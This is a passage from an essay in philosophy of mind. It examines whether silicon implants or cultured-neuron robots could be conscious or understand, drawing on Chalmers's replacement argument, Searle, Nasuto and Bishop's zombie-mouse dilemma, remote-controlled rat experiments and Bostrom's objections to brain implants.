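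Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could be this knowledge. Her remaining neurons are firing exactly as they would have without the surgery, when they would have supported a calm description of a red object. Her horror therefore has no basis in those neurons, and Searle surely wouldn't say that the chips were producing it. This argument seems decisive to readers in either camp who think that beliefs depend on what the brain is doing. A biological naturalist can still say that the patient goes blind without ever finding out, but then she, like Joe, is wrong about her own experience.

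Searle offered the story as one possibility, and he was less hostile to silicon than it suggests. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied believing that being made of transistors would prevent a computer from being conscious. His view was that any conscious system must have the causal powers by which brains produce consciousness. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he wrote that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible for all anyone knew. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, also reads him as doubting only that standard computers could be conscious. Searle and Chalmers could therefore agree that some chip would preserve experience, but they disagree about whether a chip that copies a neuron's signals also copies the causal powers needed for consciousness.

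### A colour area in four stages

A stroke that destroys a certain region of the visual cortex can leave a person seeing only in grey. Suppose surgeons replace this colour area with perfect chips. They replace one neuron first, then half the area, then all of it, and finally every other neuron that carries visual information. At each stage the patient looks at a tomato and says it is bright red.

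| Neurons replaced | Chalmers | Searle's story | Mogensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Sees bright red | Sees bright red | Sees bright red |
| Half the colour area | Sees bright red | Colour is fading | Sees bright red |
| The whole colour area | Sees bright red | Sees grey | Sees bright red |
| All visual neurons | Sees bright red | Is blind but can still hear | Sees bright red and hears, or it is indeterminate whether she experiences anything |

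Mogensen makes unusual predictions because he tries to show that someone can think consciousness needs a biological brain without having to believe in people like Joe. On the view he describes, an experience is a pattern of activity across much of the brain, and no part of the pattern is conscious except as part of the whole. As chips replace neurons, the pattern continues, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. It remains a statue of Aristotle throughout, but at some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue.

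In the same way, the patient's experience never dims. She has the original experience, then there is no fact about whether she has it, and finally she has none. She can't lose conscious sight and keep conscious hearing, since neither can exist without the whole experience. Mogensen adds that even an abrupt end to the experience need not be mysterious. If you write a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the words get fainter but the socks they describe stay just as bright, until there is no sentence left.

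This answer requires borderline cases in which there is no fact about whether someone is conscious, which Chalmers finds counterintuitive. It also requires experience to depend on the brain as a whole, whereas some scientists think that activity in the visual cortex can be conscious by itself. On this view, though, a patient with implants sees as vividly as ever, and the chips help to produce what she sees, as long as she has enough living brain for the activity of the whole system to count as brain activity. Mogensen's argument therefore defends the view that an all-silicon system would have no experience, while allowing silicon parts to belong to a hybrid's mind.

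Supporters of integrated information theory would say the outcome depends on how the chips were built. Conventional processors have very little phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, so the colour might disappear once they had taken over the area, though different hardware might preserve it.

### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Seth thinks the story fails at the first chip, because there may be no perfect silicon equivalent of a neuron. Neurons do more than pass on signals. For example, they use nitric oxide, a gas that drifts freely through cell membranes, and a chip would have to detect it in an unfeasible number of places. The example comes from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that evolution has left the brain's functions entangled with one another and with their underlying chemistry.

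Another example comes from a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which suggests that neurons fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. Other neurons receive these spikes like any others, so a cell's upkeep affects the brain's signalling. A chip doesn't need this upkeep, but if it leaves out these spikes, the neurons around it will start to behave differently, and eventually so will the patient. Premise 2 then fails, and we no longer have to explain how experience could change while everything else stays the same.

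Chalmers answers that his principle is conditional. Under it, a system has the same experiences as a conscious brain if it has the same organisation. If silicon can't copy a neuron, then a silicon brain isn't a copy and the principle doesn't apply to it. This answer protects the principle but makes it useless for learning about real implants. Seth adds that imagining something the laws of nature forbid is a poor guide to the real world.

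The better answer is that the chip should copy the neuron in more detail. Chalmers allows for replacing glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells, including astrocytes) and components smaller than neurons, wherever they make a difference. A chip that reproduced only the timing of ordinary spikes would fail because it would neither sense nor release the gas nitric oxide, but a more elaborate device could do both. To reproduce the protective spikes, the device would have to fire whenever the neuron would have been under chemical stress. It could calculate the level of that stress without being under any itself.

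That device shows there are two objections here. One is that the calculation would be extremely hard to get right, which is an engineering problem. The other is that calculated stress can't replace real stress, even if every spike arrives on time. Defending the second objection requires a reason to think that metabolism contributes to experience other than through its effects on signals. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that the physical difference between simulated and biological bodily regulation doesn't by itself show that biology is necessary. Johannes Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth appeals to may not be unique to living systems. Seth himself says that these examples challenge the assumption that silicon would be enough but don't disprove it.

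Experiments could partly settle how fine the grain must be. Seth describes measures of "informational closure". A level of description is closed if knowing what happens at lower levels wouldn't help you predict what happens at that level. Engineers design computers this way, so you can predict what a program will do without knowing the voltages in the circuits. If researchers found that spikes in the colour area were closed, a chip that copied spikes would meet Chalmers's standard. If they found closure only at the level of molecules, a perfect replacement for a neuron might have to be much like another neuron. The argument would then lose most of its practical interest, since surgeons would be replacing living tissue with something close to it.

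### What fills the role

Block's doubts would remain even if engineers built the perfect chip. He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from the mechanism that fills it. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when hit. A wine glass is fragile because of the way its molecules are bonded, but something else could be fragile because of different bonds. Functionalists identify consciousness with the role. Block thinks it may depend on the mechanism, and in particular on biological mechanisms below the level of computation, as *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* summarises his position. If he is right, a chip in the colour area could do everything the neurons did and still lack whatever makes red look red.

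Copying the function in finer detail doesn't answer this unless the copy is detailed enough to include the mechanism. Chalmers also replies that the molecules in your neurons constantly move and change while the neurons go on doing the same work. If experience depended on such details, the colours you see might be changing all the time without your noticing, and nobody believes that. He sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should matter when these smaller changes don't.

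Block's supporters can argue that the type of mechanism is what counts. The molecules in your neurons are replaced over time, but the neurons always work by moving ions across membranes, and silicon doesn't. This distinction is reasonable, but nobody can explain why moving ions should feel like anything. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers says that we have no more idea how neurons could be conscious than how silicon could, and that the default should be to think both can. A cautious patient might prefer a different default, since neurons are known to support consciousness.

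### Computation that is tied to its material

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose a position between functionalism and biological naturalism, which they call biological computationalism. They agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but they deny that you can separate the computation from the tissue that does it. They explain in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) that the brain's computation has three properties. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes both shape and depend on continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It is "scale-inseparable", because ion channels, cells and whole circuits all affect one another, with no level at which the algorithm stops and the hardware begins. It is also metabolically grounded, because a limited energy supply shapes how the brain learns and what it can represent.

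If they are right, surgeons can't replace the colour area's material without changing its computation. Seth draws a similar lesson from Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Software can outlive any particular machine only because computers use energy to keep every 0 and 1 exact. Brains use so little energy that they probably can't work this way, so whatever they compute probably can't be moved to other hardware.

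Milinkovic and Aru think a new, nonliving material might support consciousness if it computed in the right way. Seth mentions some silicon circuits that come surprisingly close. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on their components' distance from the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room, so you couldn't have copied them from a wiring diagram. By Milinkovic and Aru's standard, an implant of this sort would be a better candidate for carrying part of a mind than a conventional processor running a model of the colour area.

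The neurologist Steven Novella accepts the first two properties in *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) but doubts that energy limits have anything to do with consciousness. He also thinks that a complete simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would be conscious, and on this point functionalists disagree with Milinkovic and Aru. Voltages and chemical gradients have causes and effects, so a functionalist can include them in the organisation to be copied. A digital chip would only approximate them, but neurons are noisy, and an error smaller than the noise should make no difference to what the brain does. Milinkovic and Aru would call the result a simulation of the brain's computation, however accurate it was. Their account of how brains compute is plausible, but whether experience requires that kind of computation is a separate question, and they only suppose that it does.

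### Parts and accessories

If the replacement argument is sound, a device that does exactly the work of some neurons can sustain the experience that those neurons sustained, but it doesn't follow that the device has experiences of its own. Chalmers extends the argument to a version of the Chinese Room in which tiny people replace the neurons, then gradually take over one another's jobs until one person does everything using written records. He thinks the whole system would have experiences that the person doing the work would not share. Similarly, the patient sees the red tomato, and the chips in her colour area are part of how she sees it.

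Premise 1 guarantees that she learns and acts as before, and even Searle's patient passes her eye test, so the argument also doesn't need to show that she stays intelligent.

No present implant comes close to meeting premise 1. The closest is the hippocampal prosthesis, which imitates the output of one part of the hippocampus but doesn't copy its neurons one by one. Chalmers does allow surgeons to replace whole brain areas in a single step, which seems to help the engineers, because the reasoning about Joe depends only on the signals the chips send out. But that reasoning works equally well for a chip that has the right outputs and nothing like the area's internal organisation, such as one that looks up every answer in an enormous table. Functionalists who think internal organisation matters therefore need some further reason to accept the faithful copy and reject the table, since the patient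 would give the same reports with either.

Keith Thomas's implant mostly stands in for his damaged spinal cord by carrying messages to and from brain areas that still work. It doesn't replace any of his cortex, so a biological naturalist can agree that he really feels his sister's hand and still regard the computer as a kind of artificial nerve.

A device that adds a new ability, such as an extra memory, is harder to judge. The replacement argument doesn't apply to it, because there is no earlier experience for it to preserve. Susan Schneider and Pete Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, suggest looking at how closely the device works with the brain. They are discussing the extended mind hypothesis, Andy Clark and Chalmers's proposal that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. The owner has to take in a notebook's contents through the eyes, whereas an implant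 could exchange signals with the brain as one brain region does with another. Schneider and Mandik think this makes implants better candidates than notebooks, but they leave open whether silicon can be part of the physical basis of *conscious* experience. Someone who accepts the replacement argument has reason to say that it can, but would still have to show that the extra memory did the kind of work that conscious parts of the brain do. If the patient merely looked things up in it, as people do with a phone, it would be an accessory even though it was implanted.

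## Why implantation is judged inadequate

When a patient only looks things up in a memory chip, the patient does all the understanding. Nasuto and Bishop, in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, take a similar view of implants in general. Nasuto helped to build the University of Reading's neuron-driven robot, and both he and Bishop accept Searle's Chinese Room argument. They ask whether that argument still applies to a computer joined to living tissue.

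Nasuto and Bishop's answer depends on which part of the hybrid is in control. If the host is in control, the host supplies the understanding, so the implant isn't evidence about whether machines can understand. If the device is in control, it makes the host do things that are unrelated to the host's own needs and that the host doesn't understand. Nasuto and Bishop discuss these cases separately, but together the cases form a dilemma for anyone who hopes to make a machine understand by putting it in a brain.

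### Borrowed understanding

Nasuto and Bishop sort hybrids by asking "who is in charge". In his lecture slides *robots for brains or embodiment versus envatment*, Nasuto calls the two classes "sentient being driven" and "formal system driven". A formal system is anything that works by applying rules to symbols, such as a computer program. The first class includes prostheses, implants and brain-computer interfaces, and the second includes robots run by cultured neurons.

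They set the first class aside quickly, because any understanding such a hybrid has comes from the person or animal in it. When Keith Thomas's implant helps him pick up a cup, he already knows what cups are for. Similarly, if a native Chinese speaker joined Searle in the Chinese Room, the room would contain someone who understands Chinese, but that wouldn't show whether following a rulebook can produce understanding.

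As a point about evidence, this is right. No success with a patient who already understands the world can show that a computer understands it. But it doesn't follow that the implant contributes nothing. Nasuto and Bishop themselves mention rats that could no longer learn new conditioned responses, such as blinking at a sound that comes before a puff of air, because researchers had inactivated the cerebellum. The rats could learn again once an implant imitated the missing part. They didn't have these new responses before the implant, so "borrowed" is the wrong word for them. (A conditioned blink is a very modest achievement, and few people would call it understanding.)

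The point also has no bearing on experience, because a device could add to what its host feels even if the host did all the understanding.

### Rats that followed directions

For the other half of the dilemma, Nasuto and Bishop need an animal that a device controls. Their first candidates are the rats that Talwar, Xu and Hawley steered from a distance, as an operator steers a robot, in *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002). A patent application by Chapin, Talwar and colleagues, *Method and apparatus for guiding movement of a freely roaming animal* (2003), describes the set-up.

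The team implanted a pair of fine steel wires at each of three places in the brains of five female rats. One pair was in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that animals will work hard to have stimulated. The other two were in the parts of the left and right somatosensory cortex that respond to the whiskers. Each rat wore a 28-gram backpack with a radio receiver and a small processor. An operator up to 500 metres away could press keys on a laptop to send a burst of current to any of the three places. A burst was typically ten pulses of 80 microamperes in a tenth of a second.

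The rats trained for ten sessions in a figure-of-eight maze, where they got bursts of reward for running forward and for turning the correct way when they felt a phantom touch on one side of the face. When the researchers moved them to open ground, they immediately obeyed the same cues. They averaged 0.3 metres a second and kept going until the tests ended after an hour. On one course, a rat climbed a vertical ladder, crossed a narrow ledge, went down some steps, passed through a hoop and descended a 70-degree ramp.

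The reward also worked as a command to go forward. A rat that hesitated in front of a step would climb it after a few more bursts, and harder obstacles took more bursts. The steep ramp took two rounds of intense stimulation. The extra stimulation gave the rat a stronger reason to go down the ramp, whereas a toy car would need at most more power.

These rats are therefore poor examples of a device in charge, because the operator could steer them only by using what they wanted and what they could feel. As Talwar said in Nature News Service's *Here come the Ratbots*, "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts." Nasuto and Bishop agree that the experimenter has to treat the rat as a sentient being, and that the training works only if the rat consciously tells the options apart. They add that the rats would not do things they perceived as dangerous. Chapin and colleagues put more emphasis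 on how far the rats could be pushed, for example across brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid. The two descriptions are compatible if a strong enough reward outweighs some fears but not others.

The rats also learned, at least for practical purposes, that a touch on one side meant turning would be rewarded. Talwar went further in HeraldNet's *Scientists create remote-controlled rats*, saying they "could almost understand what you wanted them to do", but nothing in the experiment shows that a rat had any idea that an operator wanted something.

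Reports differ on which way the rats turned. Chapin and colleagues write that a rat turned away from the phantom touch, as it would from a wall. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the rats turned towards it. If they turned away, the cue relied partly on what touch already means to a rat. If they turned towards it, they had learned an arbitrary convention, as drivers learn that red means stop. Either way, the rats could use a signal that came from a laptop.

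Nasuto and Bishop grant that a rat might connect the imposed signals with its own interpretations of the world and so give them a rat's sort of meaning. The rat would then belong to the first class again, with borrowed understanding. To keep the second half of the dilemma, they need a way to control an animal without relying on what it wants.

### A mouse that turned in circles

They find one in optogenetics, a technique for controlling chosen neurons with light. Researchers give the neurons a gene, originally from algae, for a protein that lets positive ions into the cell when blue light hits it, which makes the cell fire. Other proteins silence cells in a similar way. An electrode excites every kind of neuron near it, whereas light affects only the cells that make the protein, with millisecond timing.

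Light can also serve as a reward. Nasuto and Bishop mention a 2011 experiment in which Stuber and colleagues trained mice by shining light on fibres between the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, two brain regions involved in reward. Light is more precise than an electrode, but the training still depends on the animal's desires.

The argument relies on an experiment reported in *Targeting and Readout Strategies for Fast Optical Neural Control* (Gradinaru, Thompson and colleagues, 2007). A mouse was exploring freely. When light reached its right motor cortex, the mouse began turning left repeatedly, and when the light went off, it went back to exploring. Nobody had trained it to turn or rewarded it for turning.

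In *The Beam of Light That Flips a Switch*, Chen (2007) describes watching a demonstration in the same laboratory, Karl Deisseroth's at Stanford. The researchers had engineered a mouse so that one type of neuron throughout its brain made the light-sensitive protein, and they threaded an optical fibre through a metal tube in its skull. When they switched on the laser, the mouse spun to the left. When they switched it off, the mouse stood up, seeming slightly confused. Chen notes that electrodes on one side of the motor cortex had long been known to make mice turn toward the other side, so the philosophical point doesn't depend on optogenetics. Optogenetics added the ability to choose which type of neuron to stimulate. Later devices need no cable. *Wireless multi-lateral optofluidic microsystems for real-time programmable optogenetics and photopharmacology* describes one with a probe in each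 half of the brain, so that researchers can use light or drugs on either side separately.

This is much closer to a device controlling the animal, but the light set only the direction. The mouse's own nervous system still kept it upright and guided its steps.

### The zombie mouse

Nasuto and Bishop imagine using the same technique for conversation. Experimenters present Chinese characters to a mouse as patterns of activity in its brain. They have conditioned the brain so that each pattern sets off a sequence of others, ending with the mouse pressing levers that spell out a sensible reply in Chinese. None of this depends on what the mouse wants or perceives. The mouse has a healthy body, a working brain and normal senses, so it has everything Searle's critics wanted to add by putting the computer in a robot. Nasuto and Bishop still don't expect it to understand the Chinese.

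In another of their examples, someone outside the Chinese Room asks Searle, in Chinese, whether he is hungry. His rulebook may produce a fluent answer, but the answer doesn't depend on whether he is hungry. If his questioners locked him in, he would starve while conversing perfectly, because he couldn't ask for food in Chinese. Similarly, the zombie mouse might press the levers for "no, thank you" when it hadn't eaten all day.

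Measuring the mouse's blood sugar and adding the reading to the input could repair that particular mistake. Nasuto and Bishop would reply that this only adds another symbol to process with the rulebook. In their view, a living thing acts because of its needs, while the mouse's lever-pressing would use its body's energy without benefiting it.

The story is vague about where the rulebook is. If a computer outside the mouse works out the reply and uses light to move the paws, it is no surprise that the mouse doesn't understand the reply. If you held a friend's hand and used it to write a sentence in Chinese, your friend wouldn't understand the sentence either. But someone who thinks the whole Chinese Room understands would say the same of the computer and mouse together, and would consider the mouse's ignorance as irrelevant as Searle's.

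Nasuto and Bishop seem to mean the other possibility, since they write of conditioning the brain. The rulebook would then be in the connections between the mouse's own neurons. But conditioning is a form of learning, and if it used rewards that the mouse noticed, the mouse could start to attach meanings to the characters, as Nasuto and Bishop think a rat might. To rule this out, the training would have to bypass everything the mouse notices or cares about. Nobody has taught an animal anything nearly so complex in that way. The turning mouse is weak evidence that it is possible, because that mouse learned nothing.

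### Signals with no meaning for the brain

In their later paper, Nasuto and colleagues support the argument with a general account of computation. Any running computer moves from one state to another, and a programmer adds constraints that steer these changes towards a result they can interpret. Similarly, water runs downhill whatever anybody wants, and a farmer digs channels to direct it to the right fields, but the channels have meaning only for the farmer.

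Nasuto and colleagues regard the stimulation of a rodent's brain as another set of channels, with the brain's activity as the flow. The experimenters steer it, and only they know why. They conclude that a remote-controlled rat is a formal computing system that happens to be made of living material. To have understanding, a system would need to set its own constraints. The paper draws here on the work of Howard Pattee, who studied how symbols arise in living systems. In this tradition, a constraint such as a gene gains meaning through selection, because organisms that have it do better and pass it on.

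A signal's origin can't determine whether it has meaning. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, in which a processor behind the ear divides sound into frequency bands and converts each band into pulses on one of up to 22 electrodes in the inner ear. Engineers chose the bands and the pulse rates, so these constraints are a clear case of ones imposed from outside. Speech often sounds strange to new users, but most adults who lost their hearing later in life learn to understand it over the following months. The inner ear's anatomy helps, because the electrodes lie along its natural map of pitch, and a scrambled map would be much harder to learn.

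Nasuto and Bishop put cochlear implants in the first class, so they would say that the listener supplies the meaning. That is true, but then a brain can supply meaning for signals that somebody else designed, as children do with every word they learn.

The steered rats also do fairly well on the test of selection. They kept turning at a phantom touch because turning brought a reward, and they would presumably have stopped if it hadn't. An enactivist can object that the reward was fake. Food satisfies a hungry rat, which then stops eating, but stimulating the medial forebrain bundle doesn't feed the animal and hardly ever satisfies it. In one of the team's tests, rats pressed a lever for it up to 150 times a minute. This objection is strong if meaning has to come from the body's real needs. But people also pursue rewards that do their bodies no good, and they can still understand what they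 are doing, as compulsive gamblers understand the cards they play.

The argument is stronger for the turning mouse, which had no use for its turning and no chance to learn one. Even there, Nasuto and colleagues allow that an imposed movement might be meaningful if it coincided exactly with what the animal would naturally do at that moment, given all its needs. This is a large concession because it makes the mismatch between the device and the animal the real problem, so a device that responded to its host's needs would be much harder to fault.

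### Ownership and experience

Nasuto and colleagues accept that a driven rodent still experiences the world, including the results of the movements the device causes, but they think it lacks understanding and ownership of those movements. The zombie mouse therefore differs from the zombie usually discussed in philosophy, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

They compare it to a person with alien hand syndrome, a rare condition in which a hand seems to act by itself, often against the person's wishes. The patient sees what the hand does, as a bystander would, but gains no sense of why.

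The comparison with alien hand syndrome is helpful, but it supports less than Nasuto and colleagues want. A patient whose hand undoes a button that the other hand has just done up is fully conscious and understands what is happening, but lacks the feeling of having undone it. A driven mouse could likewise be conscious of turning, and even understand, as far as a mouse can, that it was turning, without the turning being its own action. The syndrome also results from brain damage, so behaviour can feel alien without any device.

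Control by a device doesn't always feel alien. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported stimulating the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Current in the premotor cortex made their limbs or mouths move, yet the patients denied having moved. Current in the parietal cortex gave them an urge to move, and when the researchers increased it, some patients believed they had moved although their muscles had stayed still. An implant in the right place could therefore give its host wishes that seemed to be the host's own. Enactivists could say that those wishes would still be imposed, because they wouldn't arise from anything the body needed, but the host might not be able to tell.

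None of this is evidence against consciousness in a hybrid. Someone could accept every step of the zombie mouse argument and still believe that a chip in the visual cortex helps to produce the experience of red, because seeing red isn't an action that anyone has to own. For the same reason, biological naturalists can't use the argument against Chalmers.

### When nobody is wholly in charge

The dilemma also assumes that either the host or the device must be in control, but in most interesting implants the two share control. If Thomas squeezes his sister's hand gently, he decides to do it, but the software helps determine the exact pressure.

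Even in the rat experiment, the operator and the rat shared control. The operator chose the route, and the rat worked out how to climb the ladder. Chapin and colleagues count this among a rat's advantages over a small robot, because the operator only has to reward it for going left, right or straight ahead, and it deals with obstacles itself. They also suggest that a computer could take over from the operator, as an autopilot does in an aircraft, so that the rat would follow both a program and its own judgement.

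Gradual replacement causes a different problem. If chips replaced a patient's neurons one by one, as in Chalmers's argument, no separate device would compete with the patient for control. Once a third of the cortex had been replaced, the chips would be doing part of whatever the patient did, including making decisions. Asking whether the patient or the chips were in charge would be like asking whether a person or their frontal lobes made a choice.

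Nasuto and Bishop could drop the question of control and rely on the enactive idea behind it, that behaviour has meaning for a system when it serves that system's own needs. The light that made the mouse turn fails this test, but Thomas's implant passes because it moves his hand when he wants to move it. The objection would then apply to one way of using implants rather than to implants in general. Nasuto's slides are consistent with this. They list "Manchurian rodents", a joke about a brainwashed assassin in the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, among the systems that don't escape the Chinese Room, but add "not yet".

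Thomas's computer still wouldn't understand anything by itself. This part of the argument holds up well for present-day implants. It leaves open whether a future implant could be part of something that understands, as a region of the brain is.

### The engineering objections

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, doubted implants for more practical reasons. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how machines or people might come to greatly exceed human intelligence. One route he considered was connecting healthy brains to computers, but he thought it unlikely that many people would do this any time soon. His objections concern intelligence, so they would hold even if silicon could be conscious.

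His first concern was that surgery can lead to infection, bleeding, electrodes that move out of place, and cognitive decline. He also cited Parkinson's patients who received deep brain stimulators and then did worse than other patients on tests such as verbal fluency and verbal memory. Someone with a disabling illness may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person would need to expect a large benefit.

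Brain implants now have a better safety record. BrainGate, an American research consortium, has tested them in people with paralysis since 2004. In 2023 Daniel Rubin and colleagues reviewed its first 14 participants and counted 68 medical problems related to the device, six of them serious. None of the participants had an infection inside the skull, and the device caused no deaths or permanent disability. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a vein. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to sew flexible threads into the brain. Most of the threads in its first patient slipped out of place within weeks, although new software let him keep using the rest.

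| Implant | Electrodes | People | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | 21 by January 2026 | In use since January 2024 |
| BrainGate arrays | 96 or 192 | 14 in a 2025 review | Up to about seven years |
| Touch implants | 64 | 5 | Up to a decade |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | 10 in its first two trials | At least a year |

The electrodes last longer than sceptics feared, but many of them don't work. In the 2025 review of BrainGate's arrays, only a little over a third of the electrodes picked up spikes, though that share fell little over the years. HealthDay reported that 64 per cent of the electrodes in the touch implants still worked on average. A patient can benefit greatly from such an implant, but a healthy person would need brain surgery to install hardware that may be out of date within a few years. Bostrom pointed out that a computer outside the body is easier to upgrade.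 He has been right on this point so far, since the trials still recruit people with serious disabilities.

He was also concerned about bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry in a given time. Getting information out of the brain has improved most. In 2025 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who had 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. The man used them at home for more than 4,800 hours over nearly two years, and a computer turned his attempts to speak into about 56 words a minute. This transformed his ability to communicate, but a healthy person already speaks at around 150 words a minute, so the implant would be slower than their own speech.

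Getting information into the brain is much harder. Thomas's implant gives him feeling mostly in the tips of two digits. Even if all 1,024 electrodes in a Neuralink device worked perfectly, there would be only one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

Bostrom's most interesting objection is that more bandwidth wouldn't help much. The human retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them, so a screen is an excellent way to get information into a healthy brain. The slow step is working out what the information means, and a faster connection wouldn't speed that up. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister supported this view in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimating that people typing, playing games or solving puzzles process only about 10 bits a second, however much their senses take in.

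The objection doesn't apply to people whose eyes or ears have stopped working, which is why cochlear implants are worth having. It is also weaker against an implant that does some of the thinking. If understanding is the slow step, a chip that sped it up would be more useful than a better screen. But such a chip would have to exchange ideas with the brain, not just raw data, and Bostrom thought this would be extremely difficult because each brain develops its own way of representing things. Either the chip or the brain would have to learn the other's code. Talwar's rats needed ten sessions to learn how to use one reward signal and two turning signals.

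The engineering and philosophical objections are similar on this point. Nasuto and Bishop say that a signal does not gain meaning for a brain merely because an engineer has assigned it one, and Bostrom's point about formats implies the same. Both objections are compatible with a brain learning to use an implant over years, as a child learns to use its hands.

Bandwidth may also matter to consciousness, although Bostrom didn't raise it for that reason. The two halves of a human brain communicate through a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres, and when surgeons cut it to treat epilepsy, some patients behave in experiments as if each half had its own mind. If the parts of a single mind need that many connections, a chip with a thousand electrodes has far too few to become part of one. Nobody knows the minimum, and a small implant might need far fewer connections than half a brain. Growing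 the tissue around the computer wouldn't solve this, because the signals would still have to pass through electrodes.

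## Why critics reject grown tissue as well

Nasuto and Bishop expected more from grown tissue than from implants, because neurons in a dish have no host that could supply the understanding. Any understanding in a robot that ran on them would belong to the new system. They nevertheless concluded that such robots don't understand anything either, and have since extended the argument to consciousness. Their main example is the Reading robot.

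### The Reading robot

According to Schottlender and colleagues, researchers first connected neurons to a mobile robot in 2000, using cells from a lamprey (an eel-like fish). The University of Reading team announced its own robot in 2008. The press release, *Robot with a biological brain*, presented it as a first step towards finding out how a brain stores memories.

Warwick, Xydas and colleagues (2010) describe how they connected cultured neurons to a robot in *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain*. They took cortex from rat embryos, separated the cells with enzymes and spread about 100,000 neurons over an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes. Within a day the neurons had formed dense connections, and after a week they began to fire. The culture stayed in an incubator while the robot, a small commercial machine on wheels, drove around a pen. The two exchanged signals through a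 computer and a Bluetooth link.

In one experiment the robot had to avoid walls. The team first stimulated electrodes one at a time to find a suitable pair. Stimulating the first electrode had to make neurons near the second fire within a tenth of a second more than 60 per cent of the time, and those neurons had to respond much less often to stimulation anywhere else. The robot then drove straight ahead. When its ultrasonic sensor detected a wall about 30 centimetres away, the computer sent a pulse to the first electrode and, if it picked up a spike at the second, turned the robot right.

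For comparison, the team replaced the culture with a simple electronic circuit that responded to every pulse. With the circuit, 95 per cent of the robot's turns were responses to a wall, compared with only 46 per cent with the culture. The robot made its other turns with the culture because neurons near the second electrode fired by themselves.

In a later experiment, the sensor readings set the rate of stimulation at two electrodes, and the firing at two others set the speeds of the left and right wheels. This setup resembles the vehicles that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in the 1980s. Their sensors are wired almost directly to their wheels, and they can look purposeful without planning anything.

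Warwick and colleagues noticed that the robot seemed to get better at avoiding walls, but they hadn't yet confirmed this. They also suggested that some of the unprompted turns might be responses to "some thought in the culture". A stray spike is weak evidence of thought, especially as they compare the culture's spontaneous activity to epilepsy. *Black boxes revised* cites their paper as an example of the immodest claims that researchers in this field make.

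### Why animats looked promising

Despite the robot's simple behaviour, Nasuto and Bishop thought animats were the best candidates for escaping Searle's Chinese Room argument, which is about programs. Neurons don't run a program, although the system around them includes software. The Reading cultures also had much in common with a brain. They had working synapses of the types that excite and inhibit other neurons, and some of their neurons used acetylcholine, a chemical that helps regulate attention, memory and learning. As the cultures matured, their activity developed a "small-world" pattern like that of the cortex, in which neurons mostly work in local clusters but a few long-range links keep every cluster within a few steps of the others.

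Steve Potter's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology had meanwhile trained an animat to move in a chosen direction by making the pattern of stimulation depend on its behavior. Nasuto and Bishop reasoned that the same method could in principle teach a culture any association, including which Chinese symbols to give in reply to others. Living neurons would then produce the answers, but Nasuto and Bishop would still not credit them with understanding, because the culture has no proper body and because someone else decides what its activity is for.

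### What a vat would have to do

Their argument about the lack of a body follows Cosmelli and Thompson's *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010). Philosophers often imagine a brain kept alive in a vat while a supercomputer feeds it the signals it would normally get from a body. They usually assume that its experience would be just like yours. Cosmelli and Thompson ask what the vat would have to do.

The vat would have to supply blood or something like it, and the amount needed at each spot changes from moment to moment. When neurons fire, they and nearby astrocytes release substances that alter the local blood flow. The brain can also raise glucose levels throughout the bloodstream when it needs more, by triggering the release of hormones such as cortisol and adrenaline. So the vat would have to respond to the brain all the time rather than run on a schedule, and the brain would have to be able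 to control it.

Realistic sensory signals raise the same problem. A computer that stimulated the optic nerve would have to adjust every signal whenever the brain tried to move its eyes. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a vat that did all this would be a substitute body. They define a body as a system that maintains its own internal conditions and can sense and act on the outside world. They use "envatment" for the ordinary philosopher's vat, which does not meet this definition.

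Cosmelli and Thompson propose that consciousness belongs to the whole living system. The brainstem continually monitors the body and helps keep it within safe limits, and some neuroscientists, including Damasio, think that a basic sense of self depends on this monitoring. Block accepts that consciousness depends on the body, but only in the way a computer's calculations depend on a power station. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody can separate the body's role from the brain's in this way, because any change in the neurons also changes the blood and the rest of the body.

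That overstates how closely the changes go together. Blood flow in the visual cortex peaks about five seconds after a flash of light, long after the person has seen it, so the timing of the experience seems to match the activity of the neurons. Cosmelli and Thompson's view is more plausible for a general sense of being alive, which might well depend on slower processes.

The Reading culture was in a vat. Its incubator kept the temperature and carbon dioxide constant, and people replaced half of the fluid twice a week. The robot could sense walls and turn, but the neurons got fed whether it succeeded or failed. Nasuto and Bishop accept that sensing and moving may be necessary for understanding, but don't think they are enough.

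### From the mouse to the dish

The objection about outside control relies on the zombie mouse, which has a complete body but, in Nasuto and Bishop's view, still wouldn't understand its own answers in Chinese. They argue *a fortiori* that a culture with the same training would do no better, since it has a much poorer substitute for a body.

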